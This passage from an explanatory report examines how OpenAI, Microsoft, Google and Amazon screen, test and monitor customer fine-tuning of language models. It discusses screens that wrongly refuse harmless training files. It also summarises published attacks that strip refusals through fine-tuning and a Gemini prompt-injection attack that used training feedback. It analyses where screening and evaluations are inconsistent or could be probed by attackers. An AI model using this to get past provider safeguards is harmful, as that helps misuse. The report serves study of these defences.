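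Some people outside the company also saw demand shifting. Rinat Abdullin, who founded the AI consultancy BitGN, wrote on LinkedIn that fine-tuning worked but was "too expensive, risky and time consuming" for both vendors and users, as Sawers reports. Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, took the closure as a sign that the average AI engineer does not want to tune models. He added that a small group of specialised companies was training models more than ever.

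There are reasons to doubt that demand for fine-tuning disappeared. In 2025 OpenAI still recommended it to businesses as one of seven lessons for adopting AI. In August 2026 its developer guide still listed benefits that better instruction-following does not fully replace. For example, a customer can train on more examples than fit into one prompt, or teach a small, fast model a task that would be too expensive to run on a large one.

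More importantly, OpenAI had limited what customers could tune. After August 2025, anyone who wanted a GPT-5 model on the public service had to use it untuned. Some customers who preferred tuning would have chosen the newer model anyway and written a longer prompt, so OpenAI would have seen fewer use cases for its tuning service. The company's statement about falling demand may be accurate, but its own decision could have caused part of the fall. Figures on demand for a tunable GPT-5 would help show how much, but OpenAI has published none from its private beta.

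Thinking Machines Lab, which sells a fine-tuning service called Tinker, similarly argues in *One Year of Tinker* (2026) that the customisation market as a whole stayed small because it lacked a versatile, reliable, fast and cheap platform, not because customisation lacked value. The company has an interest in this view, just as OpenAI has an interest in presenting its newest models as good enough without tuning.

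### Did OpenAI's costs or safety play a part?

OpenAI described prompting as cheaper for customers and did not mention its own costs, which some customers suspected mattered more. The person who posted the dates from the email guessed that OpenAI closed the service to save money, and another forum user guessed that it might bring tuning back once it had computing power to spare. Nobody in either thread offered evidence. Closing a service saves the cost of maintaining it whatever the reason for the closure, so the savings alone don't show that cost was the motive.

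The evidence that safety was the motive is weaker still. OpenAI stopped new organisations from tuning on the day it sent the notice, which is consistent with fear of misuse by newcomers but is also the usual first step in winding down any product. After that, customers' access depended on how recently they had used a tuned model. OpenAI did not ask them to verify their identity or explain their purpose, so an attacker with an active account could keep training for another eight months. OpenAI would be unlikely to allow this if it saw an urgent risk.

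The timing also doesn't support the safety explanation. The closure came two and a half years after Qi and colleagues published, and OpenAI had since opened tuning of several stronger models. Safety may still have been a consideration inside the company, since attacks create extra work and risk for a provider, but no statement by OpenAI supports that, and the documents give a different reason.

Whatever the motive, closing the service removed the access that the 2023 attacks relied on. Since 7 May 2026, new OpenAI customers have not been able to train models through the self-serve platform. Microsoft (2026), however, planned to keep tuned versions of GPT-4o running on its own service until 31 March 2027.

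## What checks does an OpenAI tuning job pass, from upload to use?

For a supervised fine-tuning job, OpenAI screens the customer's file before training, tests the finished model for harmful answers before releasing it, and monitors requests once the model is in use. When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to tuning in August 2023, it announced only the file screening. It announced the safety tests and the monitoring a year later, when it opened GPT-4o to tuning. Customers have since complained that OpenAI refuses harmless jobs, and their reports include some details missing from its documents.

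| Step | What OpenAI does | When the step appears in the record |
|---|---|---|
| File validation | Checks the format and the minimum of ten examples | In OpenAI's guide by about October 2024 |
| Training-file moderation (text) | Refuses files whose content breaks its usage policies | Announced 22 August 2023; customers reported stricter refusals for GPT-4o mini in 2024 |
| Training-file moderation (images) | Leaves out images of people, faces, children and CAPTCHAs | Image tuning opened on 1 October 2024 |
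| Post-tuning evaluation | Tests the model in 13 categories of harm and blocks it if it fails | Safety tests announced 20 August 2024; jobs failing at this step by October 2025 |
| Monitoring in use | Watches for breaches of its usage policies | Announced for tuned models on 20 August 2024 |

### One job from start to finish

In February 2026 a customer posted the log of a supervised job on GPT-4.1 mini in the developer forum thread *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*. OpenAI began checking the training file and a validation file, which holds extra examples for measuring progress, at 15:31:07 and finished seven seconds later.

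The log has no separate entry for training-file moderation. OpenAI probably moderates the file during validation, because customers whose files fail moderation receive an error about an "invalid training file". OpenAI moderates the validation file in the same way. In the thread *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs*, a customer wrote that OpenAI sometimes rejected the validation file instead of the training file.

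Training started at 15:31:17 and ended 47 minutes later. OpenAI saved two checkpoints, which are copies of the model from different stages of training, and created the final model. In the same second, it began evaluating the final model against its usage policies.

The customer never got a result because the evaluation, which OpenAI labels refusals_v3, hit an internal error. OpenAI retried it twice and then marked the job as failed. Other customers with unrelated data soon reported the same error. Similar complaints had appeared in October 2025, in *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error*, and appeared again in May 2026, in *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again*. The October error messages named single categories, such as hate, which suggests that OpenAI runs the evaluation one category at a time.

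These failures show that OpenAI withholds a finished model when it cannot complete the test. This is cautious, but it means that customers with harmless data also get no model whenever OpenAI's software breaks down.

### How strict is the file screening?

OpenAI appears to hold files for newer models to a stricter standard. In 2024 an academic training models to classify political debate wrote in the forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system* that OpenAI had refused a file for GPT-4o mini, although the same task had worked on GPT-3.5. Another customer in the thread, training on examples of content moderation, reported the same difference. In October 2025 a customer wrote in *Fine-tuning blocked* that they had trained GPT-3.5 on a dataset that OpenAI refused for every GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 model.

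This is an observed change, but OpenAI did not link it to any published attack. The filter that Zhan and colleagues noticed on GPT-4 in November 2023 may have been an early form of the stricter screening, but OpenAI has not described either in enough detail to tell.

OpenAI's error message gives two possible reasons for a refusal: the file "contains too many examples" that violate its usage policies, or it "attempts to create model outputs" that violate them. *Fine-Tuning Jailbreaks Under Highly Constrained Black-Box Settings* (Li, Wang and Li, 2025) reports that one flagged example is enough for OpenAI to reject the whole job, although "too many" implies that OpenAI tolerates a few.

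Both accounts could be right if the limit depends on how serious the violation is. Li, Wang and Li were studying attacks, so their data included openly harmful material, whereas the academic's file held crude political posts. This explanation would fit a comment about image tuning in the thread *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*, where an OpenAI staff member distinguished between images that OpenAI skips and examples that are "outright in violation", which block the entire file. He was not discussing text files, however, and OpenAI may have changed its rules between 2024 and 2025.

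If OpenAI refused a job over a single flagged example, it would refuse large files more often than small ones. For example, if its screen wrongly flagged one harmless example in a thousand, a harmless file of n lines would be refused with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 5% for 50 lines and 63% for 1,000 lines. Some customers did report that OpenAI accepted small parts of a dataset and refused the whole. One of them, also in *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, cut a file from 120 lines to 15 before OpenAI accepted it. A fixed limit of several examples would produce a similar pattern, so these reports don't show what the limit is.

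Customers cannot reliably predict the result either. OpenAI's support staff advised the academic to check the data with the public Moderation API, but several customers found that it was a poor guide:

- One removed the 17 examples out of 900 that the API flagged, and OpenAI still refused the file.
- Another lowered the API's threshold to 0.001, so that even a very faint suspicion would count. The API flagged nothing, and OpenAI refused the file.
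- A third had the opposite experience, and successfully trained on some examples that the API had flagged.

A customer in *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* asked whether OpenAI used a stricter system for tuning than the one it offers the public. The only reply came from another customer with the same problem. According to OpenAI's help page *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the company uses "an internal version" of the Moderation API to check content in products such as ChatGPT. If OpenAI also uses an internal version for training files, the results could easily differ from those of the public API.

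### Why OpenAI does not point to the bad example

When a file fails, OpenAI does not tell the customer which lines caused the problem or what kind of violation it found. Microsoft does list the types of harm in the message for its own tuning service. One customer complained that with a dataset of 1,000 examples and one flagged political comment, nobody could know what to change. Others removed lines by trial and error.

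The staff member in the image-tuning thread said OpenAI had kept its error messages "intentionally vague at first to prevent abuse" and was working on more specific ones. The precaution is reasonable, because an attacker told about every rejected example could work out what the screening lets through. But vague messages also hurt customers who want to comply. The staff member offered to look up one customer's rejected images by hand, which OpenAI could hardly do for everyone.

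In the same conversation, customers complained that OpenAI had rejected pictures of industrial sites and of AI-generated cartoon characters. One estimated that it had wrongly rejected about 100 of 22,000 images, or 0.5%, while another put the figure at almost 80%. The staff member replied that cartoon people count as people under a policy that was "quite strict". The customer with the industrial pictures suspected that some of them accidentally showed a human face, and the staff member confirmed that OpenAI does not allow faces. However, OpenAI let customers at a high enough "trust tier" train on images of people.

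### Thirteen tests after training

OpenAI's guide to supervised fine-tuning lists 13 categories of harm in its post-tuning evaluation:

| Kind of harm | Categories in OpenAI's list |
|---|---|
| Hate and harassment | Hate; hateful threats; threatening harassment |
| Violence | Depictions of death, violence or injury |
| Self-harm | Statements of intent; encouragement or instructions |
| Sexual content | Sexual content in general; sexual content involving minors |
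| Crime | Advice or instructions for illicit acts |
| Ideology | Praise or assistance for an ideology, where it breaks OpenAI's policies |
| Data | Sensitive data; highly sensitive data |
| Advice | Advice or guidance that breaks OpenAI's policies |

Some of these categories are hard to interpret. For example, OpenAI defines "sensitive" only as sensitive data that violates its policies, and does not explain how "highly sensitive" data differs. The list also has no separate category for fraud or malware, two areas where Qi and colleagues found that refusals weakened most. Such requests presumably fall under illicit acts, which would then cover a wide range of serious harms.

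Each category has its own pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks the model if too many of its test answers fail in any one category. OpenAI then gives the customer more information than it does after a failed file screening. It adds a message to the job naming the failed categories, and the customer can retrieve the results through the API.

OpenAI suggests using this report to decide what to train on next, but that advice can conflict with the file screening. If a model no longer refuses hateful requests, a natural fix is to add examples of such requests answered with refusals. However, a forum member warned that OpenAI may reject the file because of the requests it contains.

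It is unclear when OpenAI began to block tuned models that fail its checks. When it opened GPT-4o to tuning in August 2024, OpenAI described "layered safety mitigations", such as monitoring use and "continuously" running automated safety evaluations on tuned models. It said the same that October in *Introducing vision to the fine-tuning API*. Neither announcement mentions a test that a model must pass before the customer can use it. A copy of OpenAI's *Fine-tuning* guide from about the same time said that a tuned model "should be available right away" once the job finished.

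OpenAI may therefore have first tested models that were already in service and added the block later. Or the block may have existed from the start, and OpenAI may have counted a job as complete only after the model had passed. OpenAI's changelog records the launches of tuning for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 but does not mention the block. Customers' reports show that failed evaluations were stopping jobs by October 2025.

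### How chance can decide a borderline case

OpenAI does not publish the number of test prompts, the thresholds or the method it uses to judge answers. These choices affect which models pass. Suppose OpenAI uses 100 prompts in a category and allows up to five failures. A tuned model that gives bad answers to 4% of such prompts would fail about four on average, which is within the limit.

The actual number varies from one test to the next, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random. If every prompt carries an independent 4% chance of failure, the probability of six or more failures is

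P(block) = 1 − Σᵢ₌₀⁵ C(100, i) × 0.04ⁱ × 0.96¹⁰⁰⁻ⁱ ≈ 0.21

where C(100, i) is the number of ways to choose which i prompts fail. OpenAI would block this model about one time in five, although its true failure rate is below the limit. A customer who trained and tested the same model twice would get one pass and one block about a third of the time.

The risk grows with the number of categories. The next table assumes that a model has the same failure rate in all 13 categories and that the results are independent.

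| True failure rate | Chance of a block in one category | Chance of a block in at least one of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.7% |
| 2% | 1.5% | 18% |
| 4% | 21% | 95% |
| 10% | 94% | Almost 100% |

A model that fails 2% of the time would rarely exceed the limit in any single category, but OpenAI would still block it in nearly one test out of five. Real models probably fail more often in some categories than in others, which would change the figures in the last column. The table also shows that a model with a 10% failure rate in one category, twice the limit, would pass that category about 6% of the time.

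OpenAI could reduce both kinds of error with a longer test. With 1,000 prompts and a limit of 50 failures, it would block the 4% model in a single category about one time in twenty. The longer test would need more computing and make every customer wait longer.

Chance can also affect the model before the test. Two training runs on the same data may produce slightly different models if they use different random seeds (the seed is the number that fixes the random choices made during training). *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) tested 150 tuned checkpoints made from two base models and two datasets. It checked whether safety scores stayed the same when the measurement was repeated or the training was changed slightly, for example by using a new seed. Fine-tuning made the scores less consistent.

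### Identical data, different results

Customers have reported the kind of reversal that the example predicts. In the forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer described retraining GPT-4.1 mini on a dataset they had used before, with the same seed and settings. The first model had passed OpenAI's safety tests, but the second failed. The dataset contained questions about data analysis and plans for answering them.

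A fault at OpenAI is a more likely explanation for this than chance. Someone replied in the thread that OpenAI had "rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again" and advised waiting a day or two before retrying rejected jobs, but did not describe the fault. OpenAI could have changed the test prompts, a threshold or the system that judges the answers, and any of these changes might make the same customer model fail a check it had passed.

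File screening has produced similar reversals. The customer in *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs* submitted two jobs at the same time with identical examples, except that one labelled the standing instructions "system" and the other labelled them "developer". One job finished and OpenAI blocked the other. The worked example does not apply directly here, because file screening happens before there is a finished model to test. But a screen that relies on a language model can also give different results for the same borderline text, and OpenAI's 2023 screening included a system running on GPT-4. The different label may also have affected the result.

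Inconsistent checks matter to a business as much as strict ones. One customer said it makes no sense to invest in a carefully prepared dataset if OpenAI may block the same data a month later.

### Were the refused jobs really harmless?

The best evidence of false refusals comes from *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2025), which was not a safety study. The researchers wanted models to bend rules as sensibly as people do. They asked 303 people what they would do in ten everyday scenarios, such as a request to return a shirt that had arrived torn, and used the answers as training data. OpenAI refused the training files for about half of the scenarios, while Google accepted all ten for its Gemini model.

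DiSorbo and colleagues ended up with GPT-4o models trained on explained decisions for five scenarios, including one about buying flour for one cent more than a friend had allowed. They had no such model for the scenario about driving through a red light to help someone who had fainted. A screen may have flagged the answers to that question as encouraging people to break traffic law, but this is a guess because OpenAI does not identify the offending examples.

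Political text also repeatedly caused problems. The academic with the classification task tried again with SemEval 2018, a public collection of tweets used to test whether software can detect a writer's stance, and got the same error. Removing the lines that caused the error would not have helped, because a model trained on only part of the data could not be compared with earlier ones. The academic asked OpenAI to exempt the dataset and had no answer almost three weeks later. Another customer could not train on election campaign emails.

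These reports show that false refusals happen but not how often. People rarely post in a forum when a job goes through, and most of those who complained did not publish their files. OpenAI's customers have also trained so many models that even a low rate of false refusals would produce many complaints.

A harmless file can also produce a harmful model, which makes some complaints difficult to judge. In *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?*, a customer wrote that OpenAI had flagged a $500 job in 2026 for harassment. The training file taught the model a specialised programming language and, according to the customer, contained no negative words. If OpenAI flagged the file, this was almost certainly a mistake. If it flagged the finished model after testing it, a harmless file would not show that the flag was wrong. Training on code may have made the model more willing to write threats,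 just as training on ordinary instructions weakened the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo in tests by Qi and colleagues.

According to the reply this customer got from OpenAI's support system, OpenAI doesn't charge for failed jobs, so the customer mainly lost time. OpenAI accepts some wrong flags in the Playground, its web tool for trying out models. Its help page *Why are Playground outputs misclassified as unsafe?* explains that wrongly flagging some safe text helps reduce the risk of missing harmful text. OpenAI has not published an error rate for tuning jobs that would show how far it accepts the same tradeoff there.

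### Monitoring and account enforcement

OpenAI has not explained what its monitoring of tuned models covers, whether staff review the results, or how many violations it takes before the company acts.

OpenAI's most detailed account of enforcement is in its developer guide *Safety checks*. OpenAI sorts customers' requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue beyond a set period, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to GPT-5.

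OpenAI can also block a single user instead of a whole organisation if the business attaches an anonymous identifier to each user's requests. It cannot currently reverse such a block. In less certain cases, OpenAI may delay an answer while it runs further checks. According to the guide, OpenAI may currently restrict users for risky or suspicious activity in biology or chemistry. Since June 2026, a dashboard has shown businesses which requests OpenAI blocked.

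This process doesn't cover most tuning customers, because OpenAI never opened GPT-5 to self-serve tuning. Tuned GPT-4.1 models come under the guide's general warning that OpenAI may return an error, limit access to models or block an account over suspicious activity that violates its safety policies. The guide also says that OpenAI runs safety checks on all tuned models, but for details it refers readers to the 13-category evaluation. OpenAI therefore explains its enforcement least clearly for the models whose refusals customers can change.

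OpenAI's guides and changelog give no example of an account that it restricted over a tuning job or a tuned model. They also don't state how many files it refuses, how many finished models it blocks, or whether a refusal counts against the customer. There is some evidence on the last point from the forum, where the customer with the $500 job wrote that OpenAI had wrongly flagged several earlier jobs, which cost about $5 each. That customer could still start new jobs, so OpenAI evidently does not suspend an account after a few refusals. Doing so would shut out some customers whose harmless jobs it had refused by mistake.

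## Did Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and Amazon respond in the same way?

The other providers did not respond in the same way. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, opened GPT-4 tuning to the public in May 2024. It screened training files and tested the finished models for safety. According to tests published in 2025, Google did not stop customers from training its Gemini models on harmful data. Anthropic opened one small model, Claude 3 Haiku, to tuning through Amazon, which screened tuning jobs for breaches of Anthropic's terms.

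The only change at these companies explicitly linked to a disclosure came in April 2025, when Google restricted the training settings customers could choose after researchers reported a way to misuse its tuning service. Their attack did not involve removing a model's refusals.

| Control point | Microsoft (OpenAI's models) | Google (Gemini) | Amazon (Claude 3 Haiku) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may train | Early customers for six months, then a public preview from 21 May 2024 | Customers generally, though Google gated some newer models in 2026 | Customers on request from 10 July 2024; self-serve from 1 November 2024 to 10 March 2026 |
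| Training file | Screen for four kinds of harm | No screen, according to tests published in February and July 2025 | Automated tests for breaches of Anthropic's terms |
| Tuned model | Simulated conversation; Microsoft withholds a model that fails | No safety test in Google's guide; optional evaluation | No safety test in Amazon's launch instructions |
| Use | Content filters, which approved customers can change | Automated classifiers, logging of suspicious prompts, partly adjustable filters | Automated abuse detection; Amazon may suspend access |
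| Link to a disclosure | Timing only | Stated link for the limits on training settings; none for screening | Timing only |

### Microsoft's two checks on GPT-4

Microsoft first offered GPT-4 fine-tuning in a private preview, where early customers tried it on tasks such as translation and writing code. *Announcing Fine Tuning for GPT-4, AI Studio Support, and API improvements* (2024), a post by AliciaFrame on a Microsoft blog, announced the public preview on 21 May 2024. The private preview had lasted six months, so it began around late November 2023. Zhan and colleagues had published their attack on GPT-4 earlier that month, and OpenAI had just announced its own restricted programme.

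The preview gave Microsoft evidence that fine-tuning GPT-4 was worth selling. NI, a maker of test equipment, taught the model its graphical programming language, LabVIEW, and reported results at least twice as good, by its own measures, as the best it had achieved with careful prompts or other methods. Training cost $102 an hour, and keeping a tuned model available cost another $5 an hour, or $3,600 for a 30-day month, not including any usage charges. These prices might deter a casual attacker, but Microsoft did not present them as a safeguard.

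Microsoft added two automatic checks. Before training, it screens the customer's data for violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate and unfairness. If it finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails and Microsoft tells the customer which categories caused the failure. After training, Microsoft runs a simulated conversation with the tuned model and measures how often its replies are harmful in the same four categories. If the rate is too high, the customer cannot deploy the model. Microsoft again names the categories, and the customer can revise the data and resubmit the job.

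Microsoft announced this second check three months before OpenAI described automated safety tests for tuned GPT-4o models. In the meantime, Microsoft's public account of how it tested tuned OpenAI models was clearer than OpenAI's.

AliciaFrame gave two reasons for the checks. Customers worried about "catastrophic forgetting", where further training unintentionally removes a model's safeguards, and Microsoft wanted to stop bad actors from deliberately adapting powerful models. Qi and colleagues had demonstrated both problems seven months earlier, so Microsoft probably knew of their work, although the announcement cited no researchers. This does not show that the paper prompted the checks. The checks were already in place when the public preview opened, and Microsoft may have developed them as ordinary preparation for a stronger model.

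### How strict are the Azure checks?

Customers cannot change the thresholds of either check. Microsoft explains in *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* that the thresholds are independent of any content filter a customer has set up. The page covers GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. It does not mention GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model Qi and colleagues attacked, although Azure customers could fine-tune that model too.

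Microsoft also tried to limit the tests' effect on privacy. It runs them in a private workspace for each customer, in the same part of the world as the customer's service, and doesn't store training data for the tests. It keeps only the verdict on whether the model can be deployed. A customer who disputes a verdict therefore has little to examine, whereas OpenAI lets customers retrieve the results of its evaluation.

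Microsoft's four categories are also much narrower than OpenAI's thirteen and do not include fraud or malware. In practice the gap may matter less than it seems, because tuning that removes refusals often does so across many subjects. A model that has become willing to help with fraud may well fail the questions about violence too.

Like OpenAI, Microsoft has refused files that customers considered legitimate. In October 2024, a customer training GPT-4o reported that Microsoft had refused a file for violent content (Cohen, 2024, *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*). Some of the data came from films and television. Cohen removed the conversations that OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged, but the file failed again. Cohen blamed a mismatch between Microsoft and OpenAI, but OpenAI's own tuning service has also refused files that passed its public tool.

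Another customer had Microsoft's permission to change the content filters on deployed models. Ayala (2025) reports in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* that the screen still rejected the organisation's training data for violence. Ayala was building a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, and could not remove the flagged examples without ruining it. The permission evidently covered a finished model's output but not its training data, which fits the rule that the thresholds are fixed.

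Microsoft's error messages seem to have become more helpful between these two complaints. Cohen objected that Microsoft did not identify the offending rows. Ayala's error message gave the figure 70 for violence, apparently the number of flagged lines, and had a heading for sample line numbers. Microsoft therefore told customers more than OpenAI did, at the risk of also helping attackers.

### Microsoft extends GPT-4o tuning

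In February 2026 Microsoft extended support for GPT-4o fine-tuning, ten weeks before OpenAI began to close its own service. davevoutila (2026) wrote in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that hundreds of customers had processed trillions of tokens with tuned versions of these models. Existing customers could keep training until at least the end of September 2026, and new customers had until 31 March to start.

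Microsoft restricted access by date, without asking newcomers to prove their identity or explain their purpose. It presented the extension as a way to give customers more time. The post also claimed that Microsoft would be the only provider of GPT-4o fine-tuning from April, although OpenAI still listed the model as available for fine-tuning to its remaining customers in August.

Customers could fine-tune the GPT-4.1 models and o4-mini on Azure until Microsoft retired the base models, and could use the tuned models for another year. Microsoft's timetable was separate from OpenAI's, so OpenAI's closure of its own fine-tuning platform in May 2026 did not by itself end the tuning of OpenAI models.

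### Google and unscreened training files

Google sells Gemini tuning to businesses through Vertex AI, its cloud platform for building AI applications. The best evidence about Google's checks comes from two reports by FAR AI, the research organisation that attacked GPT-4 in 2023. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso et al., February 2025) reported that Google did not block harmful training data for Gemini 1.5 Pro. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen et al., July 2025) compared three services and found that OpenAI and Amazon moderated training data but Vertex AI did not.

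The two reports are not independent, since they share several authors, and the July findings may rest partly on tests from the spring. Even so, they suggest that Google had not begun screening in response to the February report. Google also accepted every harmless file that DiSorbo and colleagues uploaded, which suggests the same, although a lenient screen would also explain it.

Google's guidance doesn't contradict the researchers. In a December 2025 version of its tuning guide, Google Cloud allowed up to 10 million text examples in a file of at most one gigabyte and set a maximum length for each example. The guide described no screening of the examples' content and no safety test of the finished model. Customers could have Google's evaluation service run automatically during tuning, but they had to configure and pay for it. The guide's omissions are weak evidence on their own, because Amazon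 screened content for Claude tuning without mentioning it in its launch instructions.

In a 2024 version of its guidance on safety tuning, Google warned developers that later fine-tuning "can inadvertently cause safety regressions" and cited one of the disclosures, by Qi and colleagues. This shows that Google knew tuning could weaken safeguards, but not that it changed its own service.

Google instead has controls that apply once a model is in use. Google Cloud runs automated classifiers on Vertex AI to detect abuse, and may log a customer's prompts to investigate suspicious activity. It also offers filters that block harmful answers. Unlike trained refusals, these filters sit outside the model, so changing its weights does not remove them. However, customers can set the blocking thresholds of some filters, according to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*. An adjustable filter helps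 a business whose model has become less safe by accident, but it does little to stop a customer who wants harmful answers.

Google may have judged that monitoring was enough, or that screening would reject too many legitimate files. Google gives no reason in these documents, so the lack of screening could also be an oversight.

### A reported weakness that Google fixed

Google did respond to a different kind of disclosure. *Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) showed that attackers could use figures that Google's service returned during training to help them write prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text that a model reads and then wrongly obeys. The attack targeted the ordinary Gemini models that other people use, and the attacker did not need a tuned model with weaker refusals.

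On 18 November 2024, the researchers told Google about the attack. Google deployed a fix in early April 2025, about four and a half months later, and told them, "We constrained the API parameters that they were relying on." The fix limited two training settings so that attackers could no longer match the reported figures to individual inputs.

Google itself linked its change to the attack, and the evidence is better than for OpenAI's filter of November 2023. Labunets and colleagues quote Google explaining what it changed and why, whereas the researchers in the OpenAI case described the company's response in their own words. However, the quotation comes from Labunets and colleagues' own paper, and they did not report testing the service again after the fix.

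Google's fix gave honest customers less control over training, but unlike file screening, it did not require Google to inspect their data. This may help explain why Google fixed one weakness and not the other, though Google has not compared the two.

The researchers had used the standard tuning interface in Google's Gemini API, a simpler alternative to Vertex AI for individual developers. In May 2025, soon after the fix, Google retired Gemini 1.5 Flash-001, the last model that developers could tune there. In *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API*, Google attributed the loss of tuning to this retirement, pointed customers to Vertex AI and said it planned to bring the feature back. The timing is the only evidence linking the end of tuning there to the attack.

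### Which newer Gemini models can customers tune?

Google kept adding tunable models on its cloud platform. By December 2025 customers could tune Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model on its list, and smaller versions. Access to newer models sometimes came in stages. In mid-2026 a customer, Dev_Team1, described tuning of Gemini 3.1 as "gated/preview" in *Allowlist request*, a post on Google's forum, and asked Google to approve a project that used real-time interviews. The reply referred the customer to a sales representative.

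On 20 November 2026, Google made supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available in the United States and Europe. The notice, in Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, covered regions and saved checkpoints and did not mention any new check on training data. Google Cloud had also put reinforcement fine-tuning for Gemini into preview that autumn.

Google was expanding its service while OpenAI was closing its own to new customers, so the question of screening matters more in late 2026 than it did when FAR AI raised it. But the FAR AI reports covered models no newer than Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Google could have added checks since without announcing them.

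### One Claude model, through Amazon

Anthropic let customers fine-tune Claude through Amazon Bedrock, where Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells access to models from several developers. At first customers needed help from AWS's experts, who began tuning Claude models with them in early 2024. AWS justified this by saying that adapting Claude for complex tasks "requires deep AI expertise", according to a passage quoted in the forum thread *Can you finetune any of the Claude models from Anthropic*.

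On 10 July 2024 Anthropic announced a preview of fine-tuning for Claude 3 Haiku, its fastest and cheapest model at the time. Customers had to request access from AWS and could train the model only in AWS's Oregon region. Anthropic wrote in *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) that its tuning technique "preserves the Claude 3 model family's low risk of harmful outputs", but it did not describe the technique or publish any measurements. FAR AI's tests in 2025 contradicted this assurance by removing most of the model's refusals despite the checks.

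Anthropic illustrated the benefits with a version of Haiku it had tuned to moderate comments on internet forums. Tuning raised the model's accuracy in identifying insults, threats and explicit content from 81.5% to 99.6%. A business that wants the same result needs abusive comments in its training file. Ayala had the same problem on Azure, where the screen rejected the material the classifier needed.

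Amazon made fine-tuning of Claude 3 Haiku generally available on 1 November 2024. According to AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku model in Amazon Bedrock*, customers could submit between 32 and 10,000 examples and choose several training settings. After training, they bought dedicated computing capacity and could then test the model themselves. AWS did not mention a safety test that a model had to pass first.

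AWS screens the jobs. When it rejects one, it tells the customer that automated tests found material "potentially inconsistent with Anthropic's third-party license terms", according to AWS's *Troubleshooting model customization issues*. AWS advises the customer to check the data against Anthropic's usage policies and to contact support if the problem continues. The error message is less informative than Microsoft's because it doesn't give a category of harm or a line in the file. AWS has not said when it introduced these tests. They may have been in place from the launch, since the FAR AI report of February 2025, three months after general availability, already described moderation of Claude tuning.

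AWS also monitors how customers use Bedrock. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says the company may use automated detection, ask customers about suspected violations and suspend their access. The strictest rules apply to recent models. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, for instance, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may review what the classifiers flag. Customers cannot fine-tune these models on Bedrock.

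### Did Anthropic open any newer model to tuning?

Anthropic and Amazon do not appear to have opened any Claude model newer than Claude 3 Haiku to general tuning. A July 2026 version of AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still listed Claude 3 Haiku as the only Claude model among more than a dozen tunable ones, with training available in one region only. By then, however, customers could no longer start new tuning jobs on it. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, AWS classified the model as "Legacy" on 10 March 2026, which ended new tuning after a little over 16 months of self-serve access, and withdrew it from that region on 10 September.

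AWS describes such withdrawals as routine, because developers usually retire a model once newer versions are available. Anthropic gave no public reason for not offering a successor. In the November 2026 version of its *Service Specific Terms*, it wrote only that it "may offer" fine-tuning services, which leaves the possibility open. Anthropic could also have private arrangements with individual customers, which AWS's public list would not show.

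Anthropic may have chosen not to offer fine-tuning for its stronger models to limit misuse, but it may also have had a commercial reason. It advertised tuning as a way to use Haiku for work that would otherwise need its larger and more expensive models, Sonnet and Opus, so customers who already paid for those models had less to gain from tuning. Whatever the motive, the decision limited the harm that a successful attack could do, because attackers could remove refusals only from Haiku, the least capable Claude 3 model.

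### Looser safeguards without tuning

In October 2025, Amazon offered customers another way to relax the safeguards on its own Nova models. AWS announced in *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025) that organisations with an approved business use could adjust the settings for safety, sensitive content, fairness and security. The offer covered Nova Lite and Nova Pro in one region, and customers had to ask their AWS account manager whether they qualified.

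Amazon decides which safeguards a customer can relax, and some stay fixed, including those that protect children and privacy. Fine-tuning, by contrast, can weaken refusals on subjects that never appeared in the training file. For a company that moderates violent content, relaxing selected safeguards could therefore be safer than training a model on violent examples. Amazon did not connect this option to any published attack.

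Customers can also fine-tune several Nova models on Bedrock. It is unclear whether Amazon screens fine-tuning files for Nova as it does for Claude, because the error message in its documentation refers only to Anthropic's terms.

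## Did preference and reinforcement fine-tuning come with new limits?

Only reinforcement fine-tuning came with new limits. OpenAI added preference fine-tuning in December 2024 and announced no new condition or safety check with it. When it made reinforcement fine-tuning generally available in May 2025, it limited it to one model, o4-mini, restricted the scoring rules customers could use, and accepted only organisations that had verified their identity. OpenAI did not link any of these limits to a published attack.

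Preference and reinforcement fine-tuning both make it harder to judge a job by its training file. In supervised fine-tuning, the file contains the answers the model will learn to give. In preference fine-tuning, the model learns from the difference between two answers. A file for reinforcement fine-tuning may contain no answers.

### How preference fine-tuning works

In OpenAI's example of a preference pair, a user asks how cold San Francisco is today. The preferred answer gives a forecast, with a high near 20°C and a low around 14°C. The other answer is "It is not particularly cold in San Francisco today." Many such pairs would teach the model to give details.

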